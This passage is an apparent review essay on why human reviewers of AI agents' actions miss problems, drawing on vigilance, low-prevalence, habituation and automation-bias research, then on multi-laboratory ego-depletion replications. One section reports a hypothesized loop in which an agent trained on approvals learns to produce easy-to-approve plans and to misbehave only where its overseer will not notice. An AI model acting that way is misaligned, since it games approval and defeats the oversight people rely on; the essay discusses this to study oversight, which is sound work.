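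The best reply is to measure the cost of effort separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured how much money people would give up to avoid a harder task. Someone who is equally happy with $2 for a hard task and $1.40 for an easy one would give up 60 cents to avoid the extra effort. The amount varied with the difficulty of the task, the size of the reward, people's age and how much they generally like to think. A researcher could measure this amount for reviewers in the morning and again in the afternoon, then predict which requests they would stop reading. It would be evidence against the effort-cost view if the amount rose but their checking stayed the same, or if their checking got worse while the amount and the stakes stayed the same.

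How much a person dislikes a task does not explain every choice. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* (2021), most people preferred the easier of two tasks, but some chose the harder one more often as the possible reward grew. How much the harder task slowed people down helped predict who did this. Researchers therefore need to measure both how well a reviewer can do the job and how much the reviewer dislikes it.

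This view makes different predictions from the limited-resource view. A bonus should restore careful checking in a tired reviewer without making the next task go worse, because there is no limited resource to use up. Moving the reviewer to more interesting work should help even if that work is just as demanding. Delegating small decisions should leave no extra capacity for large ones. The Swedish study of telephone nurses also drew on this model, which shows that it can be applied to ordinary working days.

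This view would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if reviewers at the end of a long shift kept missing errors despite a large reward for finding them. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* allows for this by proposing that the parts of the brain that do effortful work weaken with prolonged use, so after many hours a person may be both less willing and less able to check.

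## Third view: people are poor at watching for rare problems

The attention view holds that checking fails mainly because people are poor at watching for rare events and at noticing repeated messages. On this view, even a rested, willing and well-paid user could miss the one harmful request among several hundred safe ones. Psychologists began studying such failures in the 1940s, long before anyone proposed ego depletion. They have since found them in people who watch radar screens, search X-ray images, read computer warnings and supervise autopilots.

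### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, about one per second. Roughly a dozen times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. Over a two-hour session, observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and just over a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this decline in detecting rare signals during a monitoring task.

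The finding that people get worse at spotting rare problems the longer they watch has held up well in the laboratory. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review about 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement* and call this decline ubiquitous in long watches. Rats and jumping spiders show a similar decline.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Any account based on tiredness can explain why the break helped. The telephone call gave observers almost no rest, so its effect is harder to explain as restoring a depleted resource. The effort-cost view does not easily explain why urging failed, although a bonus might have worked.

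### Failing to see a signal or declining to report it

When people detect fewer targets, they may be worse at telling targets from harmless items, or they may want more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that a harmless item sometimes looks more suspicious than a real target.

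Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the evidence separates targets from harmless items. It is the difference between the average evidence for targets and for harmless items, divided by the standard deviation. The criterion is how much evidence a person requires before reporting a target. Reporting a real target is a hit, and reporting a harmless item is a false alarm. When sensitivity falls, people make fewer hits, more false alarms, or both, whereas a higher criterion makes both hits and false alarms rarer. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone cannot show whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed.

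Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether a loss of sensitivity or a change in criterion explains the vigilance decrement. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell during a watch, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in many modern vigilance tasks raise almost no false alarms. If the criterion then rises, hits drop but false alarms can barely fall, so the change looks like a loss of sensitivity.

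To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, the other words included occasional lures, which named creatures without four legs. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures, the criterion rose over time but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that many reported losses of sensitivity could be artefacts of this kind, but think dismissing them all goes too far.

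Observers may also have lapses, in which they look away or daydream for a minute and report nothing. This lowers both hits and false alarms, so it is hard to distinguish from a higher criterion. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allowed for lapses, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

For a person reviewing an agent's requests, these explanations describe different failures. With lower sensitivity, the reviewer reads a harmful request and doesn't recognise it. With a higher criterion, the reviewer has a doubt but approves anyway. During a lapse, the reviewer never takes the request in. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that some researchers also attribute the higher criterion to falling motivation. If they are right, part of the vigilance decrement is evidence for the effort-cost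 view.

### Do dull tasks create the problem?

*In search of vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that psychologists have blamed the observer for a fault in the task. People rarely choose to stare at a display on which almost nothing happens. They do it because an employer or experimenter requires it, and Hancock regards their declining performance as a reasonable adaptation to bad conditions. On this account, designers should stop creating jobs that consist of enforced watching.

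The best evidence from real work supports part of this argument. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who examined the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England. The specialists set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. The rate at which they found cancers did not fall as they examined as many as 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours.

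The average time per woman did drop, from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the specialists gradually searched for less time and required stronger evidence before recalling a woman, much as people do when targets are rare. In England, this doesn't seem to have caused them to miss more cancers. A similar pattern appeared in a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, where false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases after a break, but detected cancers also fell by 5%.

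The English study shows that expert reviewers can work for a long time without missing more, but it does not show that self-pacing protected them, because nobody worked at an imposed pace for comparison. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 publications on the vigilance decrement but only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs. One of two radar studies found a decrement, and a study of airport baggage screeners found no difference between those who worked for 20 minutes and those allowed to continue for up to an hour.

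### Why a perfect observer would miss rare targets

Prevalence is the share of checked items that are harmful or wrong. When prevalence is low, people can miss many of these items from the first minute, without any decline in performance over time.

Suppose an observer has a sensitivity of 2 and wants to make as few errors as possible, whether misses or false alarms. Let x be the evidence from one item, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless item. If the evidence from both kinds of item follows bell curves with the same spread, a target is e^(2x − 2) times as likely as a harmless item to produce a value of x. The observer should report a target when this ratio exceeds the number of harmless items per target.

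If half the items are targets, there is one harmless item for each target, so the criterion is x = 1. If one item in a hundred is a target, there are 99 harmless items for each target, so the observer needs e^(2x − 2) to exceed 99. The criterion rises to x = 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.3. Evidence from targets averages 2, so most targets fall below the criterion.

| Share of items that are targets | Criterion | Targets caught | False alarms among harmless items | Errors per 1,000 items |
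|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 159 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% | 70 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 9.5 |

The catch rate falls from 84% to 10% even though the observer's eyesight and energy are unchanged. The observer is not making a mistake, because keeping the criterion at 1.0 when one item in a hundred is a target would catch 84% of targets but produce 157 false alarms per 1,000 items.

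This result depends heavily on the assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the two ratios cancel out and the best criterion returns to 1.0. A reviewer who could lose a company's database by approving one bad command should therefore tolerate many false alarms. Reviewers who don't are either misjudging how bad each error is or considering only the consequences for themselves.

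### Rare targets in experiments and clinics

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff replicated this in 2007 in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, with students who searched for tools among other objects. When the students could not correct their responses, they missed 10% of tools at a prevalence of 50%, 19% at 10%, and 31% at 2%. False alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06%. Sensitivity calculated from these averages is about 3.7 in all three conditions, as expected if only the students' criterion for reporting a tool had changed.

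But Fleck and Mitroff also let half the students press a key to reverse their previous answer. These students missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Many of the misses were therefore slips by people who had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. The same slip with an AI agent would be harmless if the user could undo the action, but not if the agent had already sent the email or deleted the file.

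Later research confirms the general pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's criterion was 1.80 higher on a scale almost identical to d, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The effect has appeared in searches for driving hazards, skin lesions and letters, but not in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find it even in novices, possibly because its task was easy.

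In most of these experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of searches. For much rarer targets, the best data come from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players seemed to adjust to how often each type of item appeared. A person reviewing an AI's work who often sees one kind of mistake might therefore still overlook a kind that almost never occurs.

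Experts also miss rare problems in their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. This raised cancer prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

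Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Their error rates also imply that sensitivity fell from about 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the clinic, so a higher criterion may not explain all the extra misses. Interruptions or a heavier workload in the clinic could have contributed.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. In the experiment, 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls and were asked, after a quarter of the searches, whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of the analyses. If this is right, people miss rare targets largely because long runs of empty displays bore them, and the ideal observer is a poor model of how they search. But the researchers did not control when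 people's minds wandered, and some participants may have noticed a mistake and then concluded that they had not been concentrating.

### Repeated warnings

In habituation, a person's response to a stimulus weakens as the stimulus is repeated without consequence. For example, people who live near train tracks stop noticing the trains. Unlike tiredness, habituation is specific to the stimulus, so a person who no longer notices a familiar warning should still react to one that looks different.

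Anderson and colleagues tested this in 2015 by showing people computer security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with more repetitions. It fell much less when the warning's appearance kept changing. A single repetition cannot have exhausted anyone, so this is good evidence that people can stop responding to messages without being tired. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a person can recognise a familiar message with less visual processing and still make a sensible decision about it.

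A 2018 study by Vance and colleagues followed people for longer. Over a five-day working week, attention to warnings declined but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded permission warnings less and less as they installed apps on their phones, and the decline was smaller when the warnings varied in appearance. The overnight recovery is consistent with either habituation or tiredness, since both can fade with time away from the task.

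People heed some browser warnings more than others. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings, but through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The warnings differed in design and in how often they were false alarms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of habituation, but it does show that many users can keep heeding a warning.

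A similar problem arises in hospitals and clinics, where doctors ignore some of the software alerts that remind them about tests or warn them about drugs. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and compared two explanations for ignored alerts, overload and desensitisation to repetition. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. Workload itself had no detectable effect, which counts against tiredness as a general explanation. But clinicians' responsiveness to a newly introduced alert also did not decline over time, although simple habituation would predict a decline. They may have ignored repeated reminders because they had already considered them for the same patient and decided against them.

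### Automation that is usually right

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it too little, which researchers call automation complacency. *Ironies of automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes why this is hard to avoid. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator to watch for failures. Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. The operator also loses practice at the task, and so is less prepared to take over when the machine fails.

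In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally failed. They detected only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 80% when its reliability alternated between high and low. Participants whose only task was to watch the engines detected nearly all the failures.

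The last result suggests that complacency depends on what else a person has to do. That fits the idea that attention is limited, but it fits the effort-cost view equally well, because a person with other work gives up more by watching the engines. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone does not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which includes overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. They attributed both complacency and automation bias partly to where people direct their attention.

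Studies of AI show automation bias in experts too. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. Expertise reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Shaw and Nave found the same problem in a study using puzzles, where participants accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers.

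These failures can occur even when people are paying attention. A radiologist can study an image closely and still let a system's confident suggestion settle a doubtful case. In signal-detection terms, the suggestion shifts the radiologist's criterion, much as a change in prevalence does. This shift is reasonable if the system is usually right, but it makes reviewers least likely to object in the cases where they are needed.

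### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's point about lost practice to AI agents and add that users' critical judgement weakens too. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this loss would build up over months and not disappear after a break.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Users who have lost track of an agent's work approve its plans too easily. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it learns to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve, and users scrutinise them even less. In a worse version, the agent learns which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice and misbehaves only in those ways.

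*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiments, but Mitchell and colleagues do establish that overseeing agents is demanding. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, and its user has to judge them while doing other work. Research they cite on experienced developers found that some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. This is evidence that people take shortcuts, but not that their abilities have declined.

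The claim that oversight "degrades the overseer" is mainly inferred from older automation and other uses of AI. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions, but that study did not measure whether the writers became worse at spotting errors. The feedback loop is a plausible mechanism, but Mitchell and colleagues do not document a case of an agent going through the whole cycle.

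More direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed to the drop. The doctors also still did the colonoscopies themselves, whereas a developer who reviews an agent's code all day might lose practice at writing code but gain practice at reading it.

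Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is under way. This difference makes the new task harder, but people may still be able to learn it. A better test would track how many planted errors reviewers catch over several months, compared with similar people who still do the work by hand.

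### How far the findings apply to an agent's requests

An agent's permission prompt stays on the screen until the user responds, whereas the double jump of Mackworth's clock was over in a moment, and an observer who looked away missed it. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. The vigilance decrement is therefore more relevant to someone who watches an agent's activity scroll past, ready to stop it, while research on prevalence is more relevant to someone who answers prompts.

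Even that research mostly concerns targets people can recognise by sight. A gun in a suitcase is dangerous whatever the traveller intends, but a command to delete a folder may be routine or disastrous, depending on the folder's contents and the user's request. Thomson and colleagues' word task did require people to judge meaning, and their criterion still rose over time. But deciding whether a horse has four legs takes only a moment and requires no knowledge of what happened earlier.

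Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, but an agent's user often learns much later, or never, that an approval was a mistake. Without feedback, the effect disappears or reverses in some categorization tasks, where people widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. A reviewer who almost never sees a dangerous request might therefore start to object to harmless ones. However, Fleck and Mitroff found the usual effect without any feedback, so a lack of feedback does not always reverse it.

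The most direct evidence on agents suggests that attention is only part of the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents at work. They kept running tests and inspecting the results, but they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Checking again would not have helped them unless they had also known what to look for. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

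## Does a short effort weaken the next one? The multi-laboratory tests

The limited-resource view predicts that a demanding task makes people worse at the next one, even when the first lasts only a few minutes. The effort-cost view is compatible with such an effect but does not require it, and the attention view does not predict it. In 2010 the evidence looked strong, with an average effect size of d = 0.62 across 198 published comparisons. Since then, psychologists have argued over how much of that average reflects a real effect and how much reflects selective publication.

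### How missing null results inflate an average

Drug trials offer a rare chance to measure publication bias because the US Food and Drug Administration's register includes unpublished trials. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, describe a comparison of 74 registered antidepressant trials with the 50 that were published. Only 51% of all the trials had positive results, compared with 94% of the published ones. The average effect was 0.31 across all the trials and 0.41 across the published ones, so someone who read only the journals would have overestimated the drugs' benefit by about a third.

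Nobody kept such a register of ego-depletion experiments, so researchers have to infer from the published studies what went unpublished. The main clue is sample size. Small studies reach significance only when their results are large, so publication bias makes published small studies show larger effects than published large ones. Ego depletion is especially vulnerable to this bias because nearly all the experiments were small. Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) reports that 39% of the studies in one large collection had fewer than 40 participants and only 1% had 200 or more.

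Carter and McCullough fitted a line to the 198 results from 2010. It relates each study's effect size to its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to push the study's estimate from the truth:

predicted d = −0.10 + 2.72 × standard error

With n people in each group, the standard error is roughly √(2/n). The line therefore predicts a d of about 0.76 for a study with 20 people per group, 0.28 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. For an infinitely large study, which would have a standard error of zero, it predicts −0.10. The 95% confidence interval for that prediction, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.23 to 0.02, which includes zero. A related method, which uses the square of the standard error, gives an estimate of 0.25, but Carter and McCullough argue that this is probably too high.

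They also counted 151 significant results. Even if the effect were as large as the published average, studies of this size should have detected it only 55% to 62% of the time, giving 109 to 123 significant results.

The 2010 meta-analysis had addressed this worry by calculating that it would take 50,445 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to cancel the result. But if the true effect is zero and journals publish the results that came out high, the unpublished results will average below zero, and far fewer of them would be enough. Researchers can also turn a null result into a positive one by dropping inconvenient participants, or by adding new ones until the result is significant, which leaves no unpublished study behind.

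In eight of the experiments, the second task required people to make choices. These experiments had the largest samples, averaging about 160 people, and the smallest effect, 0.24 before correction. The corrected effect was 0.06, though eight studies are too few for a reliable correction.

Carter, Kofler and colleagues (2015), in *A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect*, then assembled a new set of 116 results, all from experiments that clearly required self-control in both tasks. More than 40% came from unpublished work. The simple average fell to 0.43. They concluded from the corrected figures that there was "very little evidence that the depletion effect is a real phenomenon", at least with the usual laboratory methods.

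Cunningham and Baumeister (2016), in *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, complained that Carter and colleagues had discarded most of the published literature and relied on unpublished work, which had not passed peer review, from a small group of investigators. They added that 0.43 is still a medium-sized effect. However, that figure is the average before any correction for the bias in dispute. There was also a reason to be selective, because the older collection had counted contradictory behaviour as evidence of depletion. Collins, in *Failure to replicate*, quotes a report that researchers expected depleted people to give more money to charity in one study and to spend less time helping a stranger in another.

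A more serious problem was that none of the corrections worked well in every situation. *Bias-correction techniques alone cannot determine whether ego depletion is different from zero* (Inzlicht, Gervais and Berkman, 2015) tested them on 40,000 simulated meta-analyses that resembled this literature but had a known true effect. When the true effect was 0.62, 12% of the simulated meta-analyses still showed no effect after correction with the line-fitting method. When the true effect was zero, picking a number at random from a plausible range was more accurate than any of the corrections. Inzlicht and his co-authors agreed that the uncorrected averages were much too high. But the corrected estimates for ego depletion ranged from zero to 0.26, and the researchers saw no way to tell from the old studies which was right.

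### The four tests

New experiments could avoid the problem, because a multi-laboratory test reports every laboratory's result, whatever it is. Hagger, who had led the 2010 meta-analysis, also led the first large test, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016). *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) repeated an experiment that had worked in a single laboratory. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) used new procedures designed with help from specialists. Vohs was one of the main developers of the limited-resource view. *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer tiring task.

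| Test | Tiring task | Length | Later task | People | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | Respond to words with an "e", except when it is near a vowel | Under about 10 minutes | Find the odd digit out of three | 2,141 in 23 laboratories | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | Name the ink colour of mismatched colour words | Under about 10 minutes | Ignore a flash and identify a letter on the other side | 1,775 in 12 laboratories | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
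| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | Cross out "e"s by a complicated rule, or write a story without "a" or "n" | 15 or 5 minutes | Trace impossible figures, or answer estimation questions | 3,531 in 36 laboratories | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Control eye movements in the face of distracting flashes | 30 to 40 minutes | Respond to some signals and hold back for others | 2,078 in 14 samples | 0.31 to 0.35 |

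The 2016 test repeated a computer experiment in which Sripada, Kessler and Jonides had found an effect two years earlier. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, everyone pressed a button when a word containing an "e" appeared, but one group had to avoid pressing it if the "e" was near another vowel. Participants then saw three digits, such as 112, and pressed the key for the one that differed, ignoring its position. The two groups did about equally well on this second task. Of the 23 laboratories, two found a significant effect in the expected direction and one found the reverse. If there were no real effect, chance alone would produce about one significant result among that many laboratories.

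In the 2021 test by Dang and colleagues, participants named the colours in which 256 words were printed. For one group, three-quarters of the words were printed in a colour that didn't match their meaning, such as "blue" in red. For the other group, the colours always matched. Everyone then did an antisaccade task, in which they had to avoid looking at a flash on one side of the screen and identify a letter shown for a tenth of a second on the other. The overall effect was just statistically significant for both errors and speed, but it was only about a fifth of the effect size of 0.48 found in the earlier single-laboratory experiment with the same tasks. Only one of the 12 laboratories found a significant difference in errors on its own.

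Vohs and colleagues asked researchers who had studied ego depletion to nominate tasks, then asked the participating laboratories which ones they thought would work. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every "e" on a page for 7 minutes. Half of them then switched to a complicated rule for another 8 minutes, while the rest carried on as before. Everyone then tried to trace figures, two of which were impossible to trace, and could stop at any time within 20 minutes. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip for 5 minutes, half of them without using the letters "a" or "n". Everyone then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

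The combined effect was not significant. The data were 4.4 times as probable with no effect as with a moderate one. Vohs and colleagues had centred the moderate effect on 0.30, roughly midway between the 2010 average and the 2016 result. This counts against a moderate effect but does not rule out a very small one. The result most favourable to ego depletion came from the tracing task, where people who had followed the complicated rule gave up 27 seconds sooner, after about 16 and a half minutes. In the 1998 experiment with radishes and cookies, the gap was more than 10 minutes. The newer study's 20-minute limit may have hidden part of the difference, since many participants were probably still working when time ran out.

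Weighting the 2016 and 2021 tests by precision gives an average d of about 0.07, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.12. At that size, a random person who has just made a short effort would have about a 52% chance of doing worse than a random person who has not, where 50% would mean no effect. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, an analysis of data from another multi-site project, Many Labs 3, did not find depletion.

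The 2025 result is several times larger. Dang and colleagues tired people out with 30 to 40 minutes of the antisaccade task. The effect appeared both in laboratories and online, and results differed between samples no more than expected by chance. The data were more than 700 times as likely with an effect as without one. A random person from the tired group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time.

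Dang had expected something like this. The 2021 report argued that tasks of under 10 minutes are too weak, because they exhaust some people and only warm up others, and it predicted larger effects from longer tasks. It cited two studies that had found medium to large effects after tasks of an hour or more. In one of them, *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (2019), Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski had people name colours for an hour and tested their self-control before and after. Because the prediction came first, the longer task is less likely to be just one of many variations that happened to work.

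### Baumeister's objections and the replies

Baumeister says that the organisers of the 2016 test turned down every procedure he suggested because they wanted something quick that could run on a computer. He and Vohs then passed along the experiment by Sripada and colleagues, which they had not used themselves. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* quotes a response in which they said their approval had meant "Sure, go ahead", not that the test would be definitive.

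The computer task differed from the older paper version. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, a commentary on the test, pointed out that participants in the paper version had first crossed out every "e" until this became a habit, then had to override the habit. They also worked from text that was hard to read. The computer task kept only the complicated rule. Hagger and Chatzisarantis responded that their procedure was still close to the standard design, though they accepted that it was only one source of evidence.

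Later tests answered most of this objection. In 2021, Vohs and colleagues brought back the paper task, the habit-forming stage and an experimenter in the room, and still found an effect of only 0.12, which was not significant. The 2025 test then found a clear effect with computer tasks, partly online, so using computers doesn't prevent the effect. Baumeister was right to point to the length of the task, which is a better explanation. He compares a short task to waking up ten minutes early and a long one to losing four hours of sleep.

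He also argues that most failed replications never depleted anyone, so they did not test the theory. He cites Dang's reanalysis of the 2016 data, which found the expected effect to the limited extent that the task had depleted people. But sorting people by how a task affected them loses the benefit of random assignment, because those who find a letter task exhausting may also differ in ways that make them worse at the next task.

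In 2021, Vohs and colleagues similarly found a larger effect among people who said the first task had tired them more. The analysis was exploratory, and participants reported their tiredness only after finishing the second task, so some may have struggled with the second task and then blamed the first.

The ratings also show that the 2021 tasks were demanding. People in the depletion group rated their task as much more effortful (d = 1.64) and much more frustrating (1.14) than the comparison group did. For the writing task, which required writing without "a" or "n", the gap in effort was 3.09, yet the task had almost no effect on the estimation questions (0.01). Baumeister could reply that the tasks were hard without being depleting, since the difference in tiredness was only 0.24. But the limited-resource view allows people to be depleted without feeling tired, as in the pilot study for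 the 2008 choice experiments, so a lack of tiredness can't explain why an experiment found no effect.

Baumeister's most specific complaint is that the 2021 paper's results were evenly mixed, but the editor told the authors to feature the failed analysis and bury the successful one in an online supplement. The failed analysis applied the preregistered rules for excluding participants, which removed 1,068 people, or 30% of the sample. Most of them had made too many errors in the letter task, were not native speakers or had used their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but the data were about equally probable under no effect and under a moderate one.

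The abstract reports the full-sample effect of 0.08 as significant, though the detailed results are in the supplement. The analysis with exclusions came first because it was the preregistered one. Vohs and colleagues concede that they did not expect to exclude so many participants and perhaps should have planned to relax the exclusion rules. The choice of analysis affects whether the result is significant much more than it affects the size of the effect.

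Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, go further and argue that the test is inconclusive. That is reasonable on whether any effect exists, but the upper end of the preregistered estimate was 0.14, which is good evidence that these particular tasks do not have a moderate effect.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a success. Baumeister counts two complete and two partial successes among the multi-laboratory tests, and calls ego depletion perhaps the best replicated finding in social psychology. One of his complete successes appears to be the 2021 test, which found an effect of 0.10. A new experiment would need 1,571 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Inzlicht slightly understates the evidence when he says that two massive replications found no effect, because he leaves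 out the small significant result from the same period. For someone deciding whether to hand over minor choices, the size of the effect matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

### Ego depletion or ordinary fatigue?

Baumeister and Inzlicht both accept the 2025 result. Baumeister thinks it should settle the case for ego depletion. Inzlicht, who has worked with Dang on another paper, calls it about as convincing as results in psychology get, but says it shows ordinary mental fatigue.

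Inzlicht points out that supporters of the original theory insisted ego depletion was different from fatigue, and that a few minutes of resisting a cookie or making a hard choice could cause it. Researchers had already studied fatigue for a century and usually found that it took hours to affect performance. A task of 30 to 40 minutes looks more like those fatigue experiments than like the early ones on ego depletion. He therefore concludes that the new result doesn't support the more than 1,000 older studies, most of which used short tasks. He writes that "the vast majority of those are still dead". Each of their claims, about impulse buying or prejudice for example, would need a new test with a longer task and about 320 participants.

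Inzlicht is right about the older studies, whatever the effect should be called. An effect after 35 minutes of effort is not evidence of an effect after 5 minutes, and the tests of short tasks found almost no effect. Baumeister's argument that short tasks are too weak also undermines the many short experiments he counts as support for the theory.

The 2025 result gives less support to Inzlicht's view that tired people are unwilling, rather than unable, to make an effort, since either could make performance worse. The 2021 ratings don't support his view either, because the depletion group reported being just as motivated to do well on the second task as everyone else. But their performance had hardly dropped, so there was little for a loss of motivation to explain.

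Both tasks in the 2025 study required people to hold back an automatic response to something on a screen, so the result does not show that different kinds of effort share one resource either. A shared resource should also affect tasks that have little in common, such as controlling eye movements and choosing a pension.

The effect of self-control on the next task therefore depends on how long and how hard people work. Efforts of about 5 to 15 minutes have little or no measurable effect, while 30 to 40 minutes of intense, continuous effort has a moderate one. Reviewing an agent's actions for half an hour without a pause may be somewhat like what the 2025 participants did, but answering an occasional permission prompt is not.

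### No comparable test of choosing

For the tiring task, participants in the four tests looked for letters, named colours, wrote under restrictions or controlled their eye movements. None of the tests used choosing, so they test ego depletion in general and only indirectly the claim that making decisions wears people out. The main laboratory evidence for that claim is still the set of choice experiments from 2008, which appear to have no preregistered replication.

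This gap is surprising because the replications began with a question about choice. In *Developing an open science 'mindset'*, Hagger recalls that he and Chatzisarantis had won a grant to study how choice affects self-control. They had trouble reproducing ego depletion in their own laboratory, although many others had reported success, so they did a meta-analysis. It produced the 2010 estimate of 0.62 and eventually led to the test in 23 laboratories.

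The 2008 results also look too consistent for such small experiments. All seven of the main laboratory comparisons between choosing and not choosing were statistically significant, with about 12 to 21 people in each group. If the true effect were 0.62, each experiment would have had a 30% to 50% chance of reaching significance, and the chance of all seven doing so would have been less than 1 in 500. If the true effect were 0.30, that chance would have been close to zero. Either choosing has a much larger effect than other kinds of self-control or, as seems more likely, the published comparisons overstate the effect.

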